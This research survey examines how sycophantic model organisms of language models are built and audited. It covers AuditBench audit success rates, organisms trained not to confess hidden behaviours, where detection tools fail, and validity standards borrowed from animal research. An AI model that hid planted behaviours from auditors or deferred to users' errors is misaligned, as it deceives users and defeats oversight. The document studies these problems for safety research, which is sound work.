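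There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to sycophancy. The models are tiny, and a lens can pick out words about cakes and submarines, whereas a deferential answer about tax consists mostly of words about tax. The matching covers only how often a behaviour appears, so two models that mention submarines equally often might differ in how insistently they do so, which could help an investigator. Integrated training altered only the DPO stage, and the researchers expect a behaviour introduced earlier to be even harder to detect.

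The best readings generally came from comparing an organism with its starting model. Without that comparison, the methods did much worse, and the large differences between the Italian-food organisms under the oracle nearly disappeared. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to inspect a deployed assistant, because an auditor who suspects flattery doesn't usually have a copy of the assistant from before it learned to flatter.

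### Audits by training method

AuditBench extends the comparison to a 70-billion-parameter model and to behaviours that include flattery and deference. In the most successful set-up, a second model wrote the openings of many plain texts, with no user or assistant in them, and the organism continued each one. With this tool, the auditor found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of its audits of document-trained organisms that had been trained with SFT not to confess, and in 82.6% for those trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) instead. The auditor's average success rate over all 56 organisms was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% for the transcript-trained ones.

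Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the format of the training. An organism that learned its behaviour from 40,000 articles may well produce something similar when it continues one. This method audits how the model was made, and a deployed assistant that became sycophantic through feedback on its conversations has no such articles to reproduce.

Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained organisms given SFT against confession, but in only 22.2% of audits of transcript-trained organisms given KTO. In the latter group, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Tools that inspect the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, made almost no difference for transcript-trained organisms given SFT, and lowered it by 3 to 4 points in both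 KTO groups.

Some of these gaps may have other causes. As Szablewski and colleagues point out, Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match the strength of the behaviours across training methods. They also tuned their tools on 12 organisms that had all received SFT against confession, which may have favoured that group over the KTO group. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

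The search tool discussed with Arcadia's note uses leaked training data more directly. It works because SFT makes the training texts and similar texts more probable than they are under the reference model. It should reveal much less about a habit that no particular text contains.

### How ordinary training makes a model sycophantic

Training against a reward model differs from SFT in what it can add, because in the formula from Shapira and colleagues it only reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of the formula's reward factor, $e^{\beta r}$, over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreement is

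$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that agreed half the time will now agree 67% of the time, and one that agreed 10% of the time will reach 18%. A model that agreed once in a thousand times will do so about twice in a thousand. The same reward model can therefore make agreement much more frequent on questions where the assistant already agreed about half the time, and add almost none where it rarely agreed. SFT on transcripts isn't limited in this way. It can make a model call every bad business plan brilliant even if the starting model practically never did, because the transcripts supply the words.

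This account also suggests a remedy. Subtracting

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the reward of each answer that agrees with a mistaken user would stop training from raising the rate of agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to do so, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. They haven't tested it in a full training run, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement. But nobody could test it at all on a finished Defer-To-Users organism, because that organism didn't become deferential by chasing a reward.

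Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, which contributed to the GPT-4o update, come from the people who wrote the prompts.

Preference training can also produce sycophancy when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the published training of OLMo 3, a successor to the model that Szablewski and colleagues used. The researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter version 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to a textbook. The model switched to a wrong answer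 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32% after preference training with DPO.

The DPO data contained no examples of this. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, usually one the assistant really had missed. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% versus 6.41%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. A model that learned from these pairs whether to agree with mistaken users should have become less sycophantic.

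Blank and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. DPO rewards answers that are more typical of the first model than of the second, so the implied reward for an answer $y$ is roughly

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{preferred}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y)}.$$

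The larger model gives way to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, among many other differences between them. OLMo apparently learned to resemble the larger model in this respect too, although the answers it learned from involved no pushback.

Several experiments support this explanation. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate of giving way to 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers brought it down to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones had at least as large an effect as DPO. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, as one would expect if the contrast causes most of it.

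The correlation is confounded because larger models also tend to be more sycophantic. Two teachers with very different rates of sycophancy will usually also differ in ability, style and confidence, and any of these differences might make the student give way. The intervention on the labels shows that the contrast between the teachers causes the change, but not which part of the contrast is responsible. The study also covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy.

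Findings also differ on how much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that SFT generally adds the most. On one of its tests, whose topics include philosophy, DPO added only 2.2 points to OLMo 3's sycophancy rate, compared with 8.0 from SFT and 11.7 from the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Blank and colleagues saw no further rise in that final stage. The tests measure different things, and sycophantic habits can arise at different stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, validation of the user rose sharply at SFT in all the model families, while a tendency to accept the user's framing was already present in the pretrained models.

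*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that part of the confusion comes from counting how often models change their answers. That count depends on both how much a user's claim shifts the model's confidence and how confident the model was beforehand. Suppose one model is 95% confident in the right answer to a two-option question and another is 60% confident. If a user's objection lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1 in both, the first model's confidence falls to 87% and it keeps its answer, while the second's falls to 36% and it switches. According to the paper, which compared 13 checkpoints, post-training changes a model's initial confidence far more than it changes the effect of the user's claim. The rise that Blank and colleagues measured could therefore partly reflect a model that is less sure of its answers.

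Training a model to be sycophantic on thousands of deferential conversations might teach it to set its own view aside, or might only make its views easier to change. These two effects need different remedies, and a model could reach the target rate of sycophancy through either one.

### Which conclusions depend on the route

The training route matters least when researchers are studying the answers themselves. If psychologists want to know whether flattering advice makes people less willing to apologise after a quarrel, it makes no difference whether the model learned to flatter from transcripts or from thumbs-up ratings, because the participants see only the advice. The same is true for a grader that reads answers and flags the sycophantic ones. But the model's answers must resemble a deployed assistant's in more than their rate of sycophancy, because a grader could learn to recognise the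 style of a particular set of transcripts.

The results of audits by ordinary chat seem to depend somewhat on the training route. Among AuditBench's organisms with SFT against confession, the auditor found the behaviour by chat alone in about 40% of audits of document-trained models and about 34% of audits of transcript-trained ones. That gap is small compared with the one for text continuation, which also uses only the model's output. So it isn't safe to assume that a tool will carry over to deployed assistants just because it doesn't use the model's internals. It seems to matter more whether the tool relies on leftovers from training that a deployed assistant wouldn't have.

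Results from one organism are weak evidence for or against a tool that does inspect internals. The tool may succeed only because training left an artificial trace, or fail only because of the particular training recipe. Szablewski and colleagues found that the same behaviour at the same strength was easy to read in some of their organisms and nearly invisible in others. This weakens the case for discarding a tool that fails on a strong organism. Both Szablewski and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models trained in several ways. A developer choosing between two such tools for detecting deference could reasonably ask for results on an integrated or distilled sycophant before trusting either.

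Remedies that change the training data depend most clearly on how the model became sycophantic. If a developer deletes the 3,000 demonstrations from a transcript-trained sycophant's data and trains it again, the sycophancy they added should disappear. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for OLMo 3's sycophancy, using a method that had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but the sycophancy did not change. They estimate that about 75,000 pairs drawn at random from the two-teacher data are enough to produce the full effect. Even a perfect search for leaked training data would help little here, because it would recover thousands of unremarkable answers with no sycophancy in them.

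An organism could still be a fair guide to how sycophancy works, despite its artificial training, if narrow and ordinary training both bring out something the model already had. Minder and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* cites work that traced internal directions for character traits, including sycophancy, through the pretraining of OLMo 3 and another model, and found that the early directions still steer the models after post-training. Nobody has shown that training brought out something already present in the organisms discussed here, and an organism trained to imitate another model's deferential style might have learned something new instead.

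Researchers who want sycophancy with a known cause, produced in a realistic way, could start from Blank and colleagues' set-up. By changing only which models write the preferred and rejected answers, they produced versions of OLMo 3 that gave way between 0.6% and 35% of the time, without using any sycophantic examples. The least sycophantic versions could serve as controls for the others. These models would lack a clean trigger, and they would differ in more than sycophancy, because a model trained on a 32-billion-parameter teacher's answers also learns much else from them. But an auditing tool that found the sycophancy could not have relied on sycophantic examples in the training data.

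## Whether the rest of the model has to stay normal

Training a model to defer to users can also change unrelated behavior. The model may reason less well, ignore instructions or start quoting its training data. These side effects can distort an experiment. A model that has become worse at noticing mistakes can look more sycophantic than it is. Auditors also get a clue they wouldn't get from a deployed assistant if the model keeps mentioning a fictional company from its training documents.

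### Arcadia's tests and the replies

Arcadia Alignment tested three groups of published organisms: AuditBench's models, models trained to play characters (a poetic one, for example), and models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on harmful data. It used these measures:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a length limit
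- XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests
- how well the model predicts a million tokens of web text
- preference coherence, a score from 0 to 1 based on the model's choices between pairs of outcomes

Most of the organisms did well on MMLU, but nearly all lost a lot of preference coherence. They also followed instructions considerably less well and predicted web text less accurately. None stayed close to its starting model on every test.

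Arcadia also read some of the organisms' answers and found two faults. Qwen 3 normally reasons inside a marked block before it answers. The starting model used these blocks correctly every time, but AuditBench's Defer-To-Users version did so only 56% of the time. It sometimes left out the markers and sometimes filled the block with stray fragments, such as the Chinese for "law enforcement". When Arcadia forced it to open a block, it still seemed able to reason effectively.

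Organisms also leaked their training data. When asked for a case in which efficiency had harmed ethics, the deference model cited the development of PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in its training documents. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the flattery model credited PRISM-4's way of mixing analysis with personal praise.

Arcadia counted such leaks in 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, Nexus, appeared in 15.2% of the completions. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as documented fact. If the sample is representative, roughly 3 in 100 completions described the hidden behaviour when the prompt gave no reason to.

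One of AuditBench's makers replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a chat format that has no thinking markers, because it's harder to stop a model from revealing its secrets when it reasons in writing. This probably explains the 56%, and AuditBench's core results came from Llama models anyway, so the figure is poor evidence against those results. It should still worry anyone who borrows the Qwen versions. The reply doesn't explain the leaks. Arcadia's count covers only Qwen, but the document-trained Llama models probably leak too, since AuditBench's auditor did so well when it let them continue plain text.

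The critic who found "fried" too strong a word thought most of the evidence was weak. The critic argued that it isn't clear a chat model should be good at predicting web pages, and that a model pushed hard towards goodness will naturally refuse a little more. MMLU losses were small, except in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny. The critic accepted that preference coherence might point to something real, and was surprised that one of the "goodness" models had become worse at following instructions. In the critic's view, the model organisms are about as good at being assistants as they were before, but their quirks surface too readily, much as Claude is preoccupied with being Claude.

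The criticism is convincing about web text and MMLU. But if the only problem is that quirks surface too readily, that is still serious for AuditBench, which is meant to compare auditing tools.

### Which losses belong to sycophancy

Some of what looks like damage is part of the behaviour researchers wanted. If a user asks for a one-word answer and a sycophantic model adds "What a perceptive question!", the flattery itself breaks the instruction. A judge of chat quality may also mark the response down for the flattery. Removing these failures would mean removing some of the flattery.

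Sycophancy can't explain other losses. MMLU questions don't include a user's opinion, so a purely deferential model has nobody to defer to and should score as well as its starting model. Broken thinking blocks and stray mentions of PRISM-4 don't please users either. Preference coherence is harder to classify. A model that adopts each user's tastes might well have few stable preferences, but Arcadia saw similar drops in coherence in model organisms that weren't sycophantic, so sycophancy can't be the whole explanation.

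Researchers can separate deference from ignorance by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's wrong answer attached. Suppose the starting model answers 90 of 100 neutral questions correctly and the organism only 70. When users suggest wrong answers, the organism agrees with 80 of them. If those 80 include all 30 questions it got wrong when asked neutrally, it abandoned a correct answer on 50 of the 70 it had got right. Its rate of deference is then 71% rather than 80%, and the other 30 agreements may be due to ignorance. It also helps to include users who are right, because a sycophant will agree with them too, while a model that can't tell which answers are correct will contradict some of them.

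A matched control would cover more kinds of damage. The researchers would train a second model on the same prompts, with answers written by the same author in the same style, except that these answers would correct the user's mistakes. If both models lost preference coherence, the cause would be something in the training other than deference.

Short factual questions may not reveal the most important damage from training. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* (2026), Prasanna, Xu and colleagues trained models on another model's answers to everyday chat prompts. The trained models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some became much worse at difficult mathematics, which requires long reasoning, even when the model that wrote the answers was stronger. A sycophantic model trained on another model's transcripts could therefore pass a test of general knowledge and still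 miss a user's mistake in a long calculation.

Their tentative explanation is that imitation forces the student to reason in a style it isn't good at. In one experiment, they trained a student on mixed data, where a label in the prompt indicated which style to use. Its mathematics got worse only under the label for the other model's style, so the training hadn't damaged its reasoning everywhere. A little further training on the student's own earlier answers to chat prompts usually restored most of what it had lost.

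They also found that reasoning models lost less when trained only on final answers, with reasoning switched off during training and back on at test time. But when a commenter under Arcadia's note adjusted all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way, the model completely lost its ability to reason. Anyone who trains a reasoning model to be sycophantic should therefore check its reasoning directly.

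### How Wang, Bau and Wallace check an organism

Wang and colleagues propose checking every organism against three objectives. It should show the target behaviour, keep the starting model's general abilities, and produce natural outputs. They count an organism's internal activity as part of its outputs. The target and counterfactual rates measure the first objective.

They test general abilities with MMLU and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 chat questions. If the organism has a specialism, they add a test of that. They divide each score by the starting model's score and cap the ratio at 1.

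To measure how natural an organism's written reasoning is, they give it and its starting model the same school mathematics problems and keep those that both solve. A judge studies some labelled examples from each and then has to tell which model wrote a new piece of reasoning. If the judge is right with frequency $d$, the score is

$$\min\{2(1-d),\,1\}.$$

The score is 0 if the judge is always right and 1 if the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time. For internal activity, the average activation difference is converted into tokens, as Minder and colleagues did, and the score is 1 minus the share of those tokens that relate to the planted behaviour.

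Wang and colleagues used these measures to compare SFT and DPO on their clinical models, versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a planted bias about patients' age, race or sex. They included only models that had learned the bias well enough. The DPO models kept between 88% and 99% of the starting model's accuracy on general medical questions, depending on the bias, while the SFT models kept between 74% and 89%. Scores on MMLU moved the same way, but by less.

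This was not plain DPO, though. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, so training can widen the gap while making both answers less likely. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards the preferred answer's own probability:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-0.5\,\log\pi(y^+\mid x).$$

Without the extra term, the age-biased models gave no readable answer 43% of the time, and some repeated a single token endlessly. Their average target rate fell from 63% to 17%. A researcher who switches from SFT to DPO to protect the rest of the model may need a similar correction.

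The clinical models also learned only which option to choose, not how to explain it. Training on whole conversations, as AuditBench does for its transcript-trained sycophants, might do more or less damage. DPO's advantage did recur in other model organisms. Wang and colleagues took 80 small models that other researchers had trained by SFT to follow a hidden rule about which cars to buy, and retrained them with DPO on the same rules. The originals averaged 86% of their starting model's score on chat but only 47% on natural reasoning, and retraining significantly improved both.

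### Does a healthier model hide its behaviour better?

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that is close to normal is harder to audit. They used 163 clinical models: 61 with the race bias, 59 with the gender bias and 43 with the age bias. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's answers and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. In some runs, the agent also had one of three tools for inspecting or altering the model's internal activity. A judge scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

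Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which converts a model's internal activity into tokens, and counted how many of the tokens related to the bias. Race-biased models with better medical accuracy tended to have more bias-related tokens (a correlation of +0.49), while gender-biased models with better chat quality tended to have fewer (−0.40).

These two figures use different measures of health. The full results show that the direction also differs when the measure is the same:

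| Planted bias | Chat quality and visible bias | Medical accuracy and visible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Age | −0.49 | −0.33 |

One possible explanation is that a capable model thinks more explicitly about some biases than about others. When race-biased models chose the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time. The figure was 44% for sex and 9% for age. A model that reasons well about ancestry and dosage may use more of the relevant words, so a tool that looks for those words would find more of them. Three biases are too few to establish this. If it is true, a sycophantic model that reasons "the user seems sure, so I should agree" would become easier to catch as its reasoning improved, but one that agrees without thinking about it would not.

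The link with successful audits is weaker. Wang and colleagues report 60 correlations between a measure of health and the auditor's score, and only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. In that one (−0.37), the auditor without special tools did worse on gender-biased models with better chat quality. The auditor may not have investigated thoroughly, since it used on average only 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had no tools. Many of the 163 models are also closely related (58 are DPO models merged part of the way back towards the starting model), so they provide much less evidence than 163 independently trained models would.

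Wang and colleagues also show how such correlations can mislead. Among the original car-buying models, interpretability tools recovered the hidden rule better from models that had kept more of their general ability. But the same was true of an agent that saw only ten of the model's decisions and never interacted with it, and the model's general ability could not have helped that agent. Simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when a model learns them. Once they controlled for the complexity of the rule, the correlations disappeared. The same problem could arise with sycophants. "Agree with everybody" may be easier both to learn and to detect than "side with people who complain about their partners", so comparing the two could make it seem that a model is easier to audit because it is healthy. The clinical results are less exposed to this problem because they compare models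 with the same bias.

Szablewski and colleagues found that integrated training often made a behaviour harder to read, but this can't be mainly because it kept the models more normal. Wang and colleagues also measured those organisms and found that the integrated ones were close to ordinary OLMo 2, with chat scores between 5.16 and 5.59 compared with its 5.34. The models that received DPO afterwards, without any unrelated data, were about as close, with scores between 5.19 and 5.30, yet only the integrated models were consistently among the hardest to read.

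The kind of tool also matters. Across 19 of these organisms, MMLU scores correlated with the success of the logit lens when it was applied to an organism on its own (+0.76), but had almost no correlation with the success of activation oracles that compared the organism with its starting model (−0.08). Most of the first correlation came from the difference between DPO and SFT, since the DPO models were both more capable and easier to read with the logit lens. Perhaps a healthy model represents its quirk more legibly, while integrated training leaves less difference for a comparison to detect. Nobody has tested this on a sycophantic model.

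### Mixing in ordinary data

A popular way to keep an organism normal is to mix unrelated text into its training data. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible, provided the model still learns the target behaviour. They added up to two web pages for every training document about a false fact. One web page for every ten documents greatly reduced the traces of the training in the models' activations. With one page per document, their auditing agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of the training.

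The drawback was that the models learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. A model that has only partly learned a fact may show weaker traces for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by matching their models' target rates. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the added data made the behaviour substantially harder to read in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. It reduced accuracy by 17.4 points on average in models distilled from transcript-trained teachers and raised it by 9.8 points in those distilled from document-trained ones. They conclude that a model trained on mixed data isn't necessarily a harder test.

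Wang and colleagues applied Minder and colleagues' kind of measurement to the document-trained cake models from that study. With web text mixed in, about 25% of the tokens related to baking, compared with about 23% without it. So different tools alone don't explain why mixing in web text failed to reduce the traces.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do it. In all six of their comparisons, an equal amount of chat data made the model's written reasoning less natural. The table gives scores relative to the starting model, which has a score of 1:

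| Bias and training method | Natural reasoning, without → with chat data | Medical accuracy, without → with chat data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, SFT | 0.950 → 0.804 | 0.741 → 0.712 |
| Age, DPO | 0.970 → 0.884 | 0.875 → 0.935 |
| Race, SFT | 0.914 → 0.759 | 0.891 → 0.858 |
| Race, DPO | 0.953 → 0.887 | 0.988 → 0.998 |
| Gender, SFT | 0.942 → 0.785 | 0.791 → 0.957 |
| Gender, DPO | 0.963 → 0.935 | 0.960 → 0.977 |

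The models picked up the style of the chat data. One dataset is heavily formatted, and DPO models trained with it used bullet points in 11.1% of their solutions to math problems, compared with 1.5% for the starting model. Another dataset is terse, and training with it made the solutions about half as long. Models trained on chat data alone, with no medical questions, had similarly unnatural reasoning, which shows that the chat data caused the change.

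The advice depends on what the organism is for. Someone testing whether a monitor can spot deference in a model's written reasoning should care about the change in style, but accuracy should probably matter more to someone measuring how often a model accepts false medical claims. Chat data improved medical accuracy in four of the six comparisons, once by a lot, and the clinical models' activations had hardly any traces for it to remove.

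Who wrote the extra text may matter most. All three teams mixed in text that the organism's starting model had not written. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude that expressed a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the model less likely to act in its own interest. The training worked but lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Mixing in everyday prompts that Qwen had answered itself recovered most of the lost score and kept the new behaviour. When they used Claude's answers to the same prompts instead, the score did not recover.

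Adding Qwen's own answers after the main training instead of during it restored the GPQA score, but the trained behaviour faded. Repairing a sycophantic model's damaged capabilities after training could therefore remove some of its sycophancy.

Smaller experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy suggest that the extra text should be close to the student's own way of writing, though the student doesn't have to write it. They trained a small Qwen model, the student, to show concern for animals or for its own survival, and varied which model rewrote the training answers. Rewrites by the student preserved more of its GPQA score than rewrites by GPT-4.1, but produced the trait less strongly. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved the score about as well as the student's own.

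AuditBench used 3,000 everyday conversations written by Claude to try to keep each transcript-trained Llama model normal. If de la Fuente and Conmy's results carry over, Llama's own answers to the same prompts would have protected its abilities better. The next builder of a sycophant could easily try this, but it isn't certain to help. De la Fuente and Conmy measured ability mainly with GPQA and did not check whether the model still reasoned well on prompts resembling its special training, which for a sycophant are prompts where the user makes a mistake.

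### When the measures become targets

Wang and colleagues share Arcadia's worry that builders will optimise organisms for these measures. For example, a builder who looked only at traces in the activations might add a lot of chat data and never notice that the model had begun to reason in a style that wasn't its own. Wang and colleagues face some of this risk, since their training method aims for good scores on the measures they use to judge the result. Merging a model back towards its starting model must eventually improve its scores, because the starting model scores perfectly by definition. Builders could reduce the risk by reserving a few measures for checking the finished organism.

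A perfect score would also be a strange goal for a sycophantic organism. The measures compare the organism with the model it was built from, but ordinary training that makes an assistant sycophantic also changes it in other ways. OLMo 3 gave way to users more often after preference training, which was also meant to improve its answers, so a judge could probably tell its reasoning before that training from its reasoning after. OLMo 3 might therefore look less natural by these measures than a carefully merged organism, even though its sycophancy came from real training. Comparing an organism with its starting model helps find broken reasoning and leaked documents, but a builder who wants to imitate a deployed assistant also has to compare the organism with one.

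## How to tell whether findings carry over to deployed assistants

Suppose a developer finds a treatment that halves how often a deliberately built sycophantic model gives in to users who are wrong, and wants to know whether it would help a deployed assistant. The developer might expect it to help because the two models behave alike, because they became sycophantic in the same way, or because earlier treatments had similar effects on both. Medical researchers who study human diseases in animals use these as separate standards, since an animal can meet one and fail the others.

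### What an organism represents

Researchers need to specify what a model represents before they can judge how good it is. Ankeny and Leonelli, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish an organism's representational target, the phenomenon under study, from its representational scope, the range of other organisms to which the results should extend. For a Defer-To-Users organism, the target might be agreement with factual mistakes, and the scope might be every chat assistant or only those built on Llama.

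How widely a finding will hold is hard to judge in advance. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, describe a gene for an important synaptic protein that also exists in a distant relative of animals. The protein has kept recognisable parts there but sits in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job. They advise biologists to estimate scope afterwards, by comparing results from several organisms. Shared ancestry does make it plausible that a result in mice will hold in humans. A deliberately built sycophantic model is similarly related to its own starting model, but not to an assistant that another company trained separately.

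How closely a model organism must match its target also depends on its role. A surrogate stands in for a specific target. It has to match only in the processes that matter to the study, but it must respond to interventions as the target would. An exemplar represents a whole class, as the fruit fly does for invertebrate genetics. A constructed sycophant is a surrogate when a developer tests a remedy on it before applying that remedy to one assistant. It is an exemplar when a researcher uses it to draw conclusions about sycophancy in language models generally, which requires much more evidence.

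Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2026), in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, argue that an organism is a physical carrier of models rather than a model itself. Scientists select and interpret some of its parts or behaviours, and only these represent anything. In this sense, one constructed sycophant can carry several models. One researcher might use its answers to represent what users read, and another its internal activity to represent how assistants come to defer. The answers could be a good model even if the internal activity is a bad one, so it makes little sense to ask whether the organism as a whole is valid.

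### Three standards from research on depression

The standards come from Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, a review of 18 ways to produce something like depression in animals or to screen drugs for it. Willner judged them on three kinds of validity:

- **Face validity** means that the model looks like the condition. It should share several features with depression, preferably ones that other disorders lack, and it shouldn't have features that patients never show.
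- **Construct validity** means that the resemblance has the right basis. The animal's behaviour and the human symptom should correspond in origin, and the symptom should be an established part of depression.
- **Predictive validity** means that the model responds to the right treatments. It should pick out drugs that help patients, without missing any (an error of omission) or including drugs that don't work (an error of commission). Drugs that are more potent in patients should also be more potent in the model.

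A model can have some predictive validity with no face validity. For example, antidepressants stop certain rats from killing mice, which looks nothing like recovery from depression. Willner rated this test's predictive validity as only moderate, partly because stimulants and some antihistamines have the same effect.

An animal can also be a good model of the wrong condition. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) discusses infant monkeys that researchers separated from their mothers. The monkeys protested and then became inactive, much as separated human infants do, and presumably for the same reason. But there is no consensus on how this infant condition relates to depression in adults. Likewise, a deliberately built sycophantic model might accurately reproduce how assistants give in on arithmetic, yet we might learn little from it about why they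 take sides in a quarrel.

*Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, by Belzung and Lemoine, divides construct validity into pathogenic validity, which concerns the cause of a condition, and mechanistic validity, which concerns its mechanism. For a deliberately built sycophantic model, the cause is the training that made it sycophantic, and the mechanism is whatever happens inside it when it defers. Artificial training counts against the model's pathogenic validity but leaves its mechanistic validity open, because two kinds of training could produce the same internal process.

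### The standards applied to one constructed sycophant

Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* is a useful test case because other researchers have tried its treatments on ordinary models. Africa and Mani trained their sycophantic model organisms to confirm users' correct answers about greatest common divisors, then tested them on incorrect answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

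The organism has some face validity, since deployed assistants also tell users that wrong answers are right. But its sycophantic answers follow a rigid template of validation and praise, and an extra feature like this counts against a model under Willner's criteria. The test also covers only one kind of arithmetic.

Africa and Mani's model organisms show that supervised training only on examples where agreement is deserved can make a model confirm wrong answers too. This cause of sycophancy is more realistic than it looks, since ordinary assistants also see many such examples in training.

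It is less clear that the mechanism carries over. A model that saw only correct suggestions in training may have learned to confirm them without calculating, because checking them would never have changed its answer. A deployed assistant that gives way to pushback has often just worked out the right answer itself. Researchers could look for this difference by asking the organism for the divisor without suggesting one. They could also check whether its later layers distinguish genuine from sycophantic agreement, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found in ordinary models. If the layers don't, the organism is a poor guide to how those models defer.

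Predictive validity is where the organism does worst. Africa and Mani tried two treatments that use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt $x$ asks for the divisor of two numbers, and the wrapped prompt $x'$ adds the user's wrong answer. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes that answer $y$ more likely on the wrapped one by minimising

$$-\log \pi(y\mid x').$$

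Activation consistency training instead pushes the model's activations on the wrapped prompt towards its activations on the clean one. Both methods should teach the model to ignore what the user believes.

Activation consistency training raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. The bias-augmented version raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so it is unclear whether it usually raises or lowers sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues (2025) had reported the opposite for ordinary aligned models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. A developer who had tried these treatments only on Africa and Mani's organisms would have made what Willner calls an error of omission by rejecting treatments that apparently help ordinary models.

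Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the fact that consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt. An ordinary model usually answers a clean prompt honestly, whereas their organisms' answers often already contain the misbehaviour. This is plausible but a little puzzling, because a clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with. Perhaps the organisms validate and praise users anyway.

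The starting model matters too. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in organisms built on the pretrained versions, but changed it by −0.2 points in those built on the chat versions. Deployed assistants have been through chat training, so the second result is probably the better guide to them. It shows no increase in sycophancy, but it also doesn't reproduce the benefit that Irpan and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and tests, so they aren't a controlled comparison. Africa and Mani also leave open whether their organisms are good proxies for deployed models.

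### Agreement across independent routes

In *Three types of model organism*, Ward suggests building several organisms of the same kind by independent training routes. If they all show the same behavior, we can be more confident that the real system would show it too. Athéa and Heck give biologists similar advice.

The weak point is independence. Suppose a finding is false of deployed assistants. With probability $s$, all the routes share an artefact that produces the finding anyway. Otherwise, each route produces it by accident with probability $f$. The chance that $k$ routes all agree on the false finding is then

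$$s+(1-s)f^{k}.$$

With the invented values $s=0.2$ and $f=0.3$, one route gives the false finding 44% of the time, and three routes all give it 22% of the time. Using ten routes lowers this only to 20%, because adding routes doesn't remove an artefact they all share. If the routes shared no artefact, three of them would all give the false finding less than 3% of the time.

AuditBench instils behaviours by training on either transcripts or documents, but the two methods are less independent than they seem. Claude wrote both the transcripts and the documents, both concern the fictional PRISM-4, and in the main set both are used to train the same Llama model. If a tool succeeds on both kinds of model because it picks up traces of PRISM-4, that agreement is not evidence about deployed assistants.

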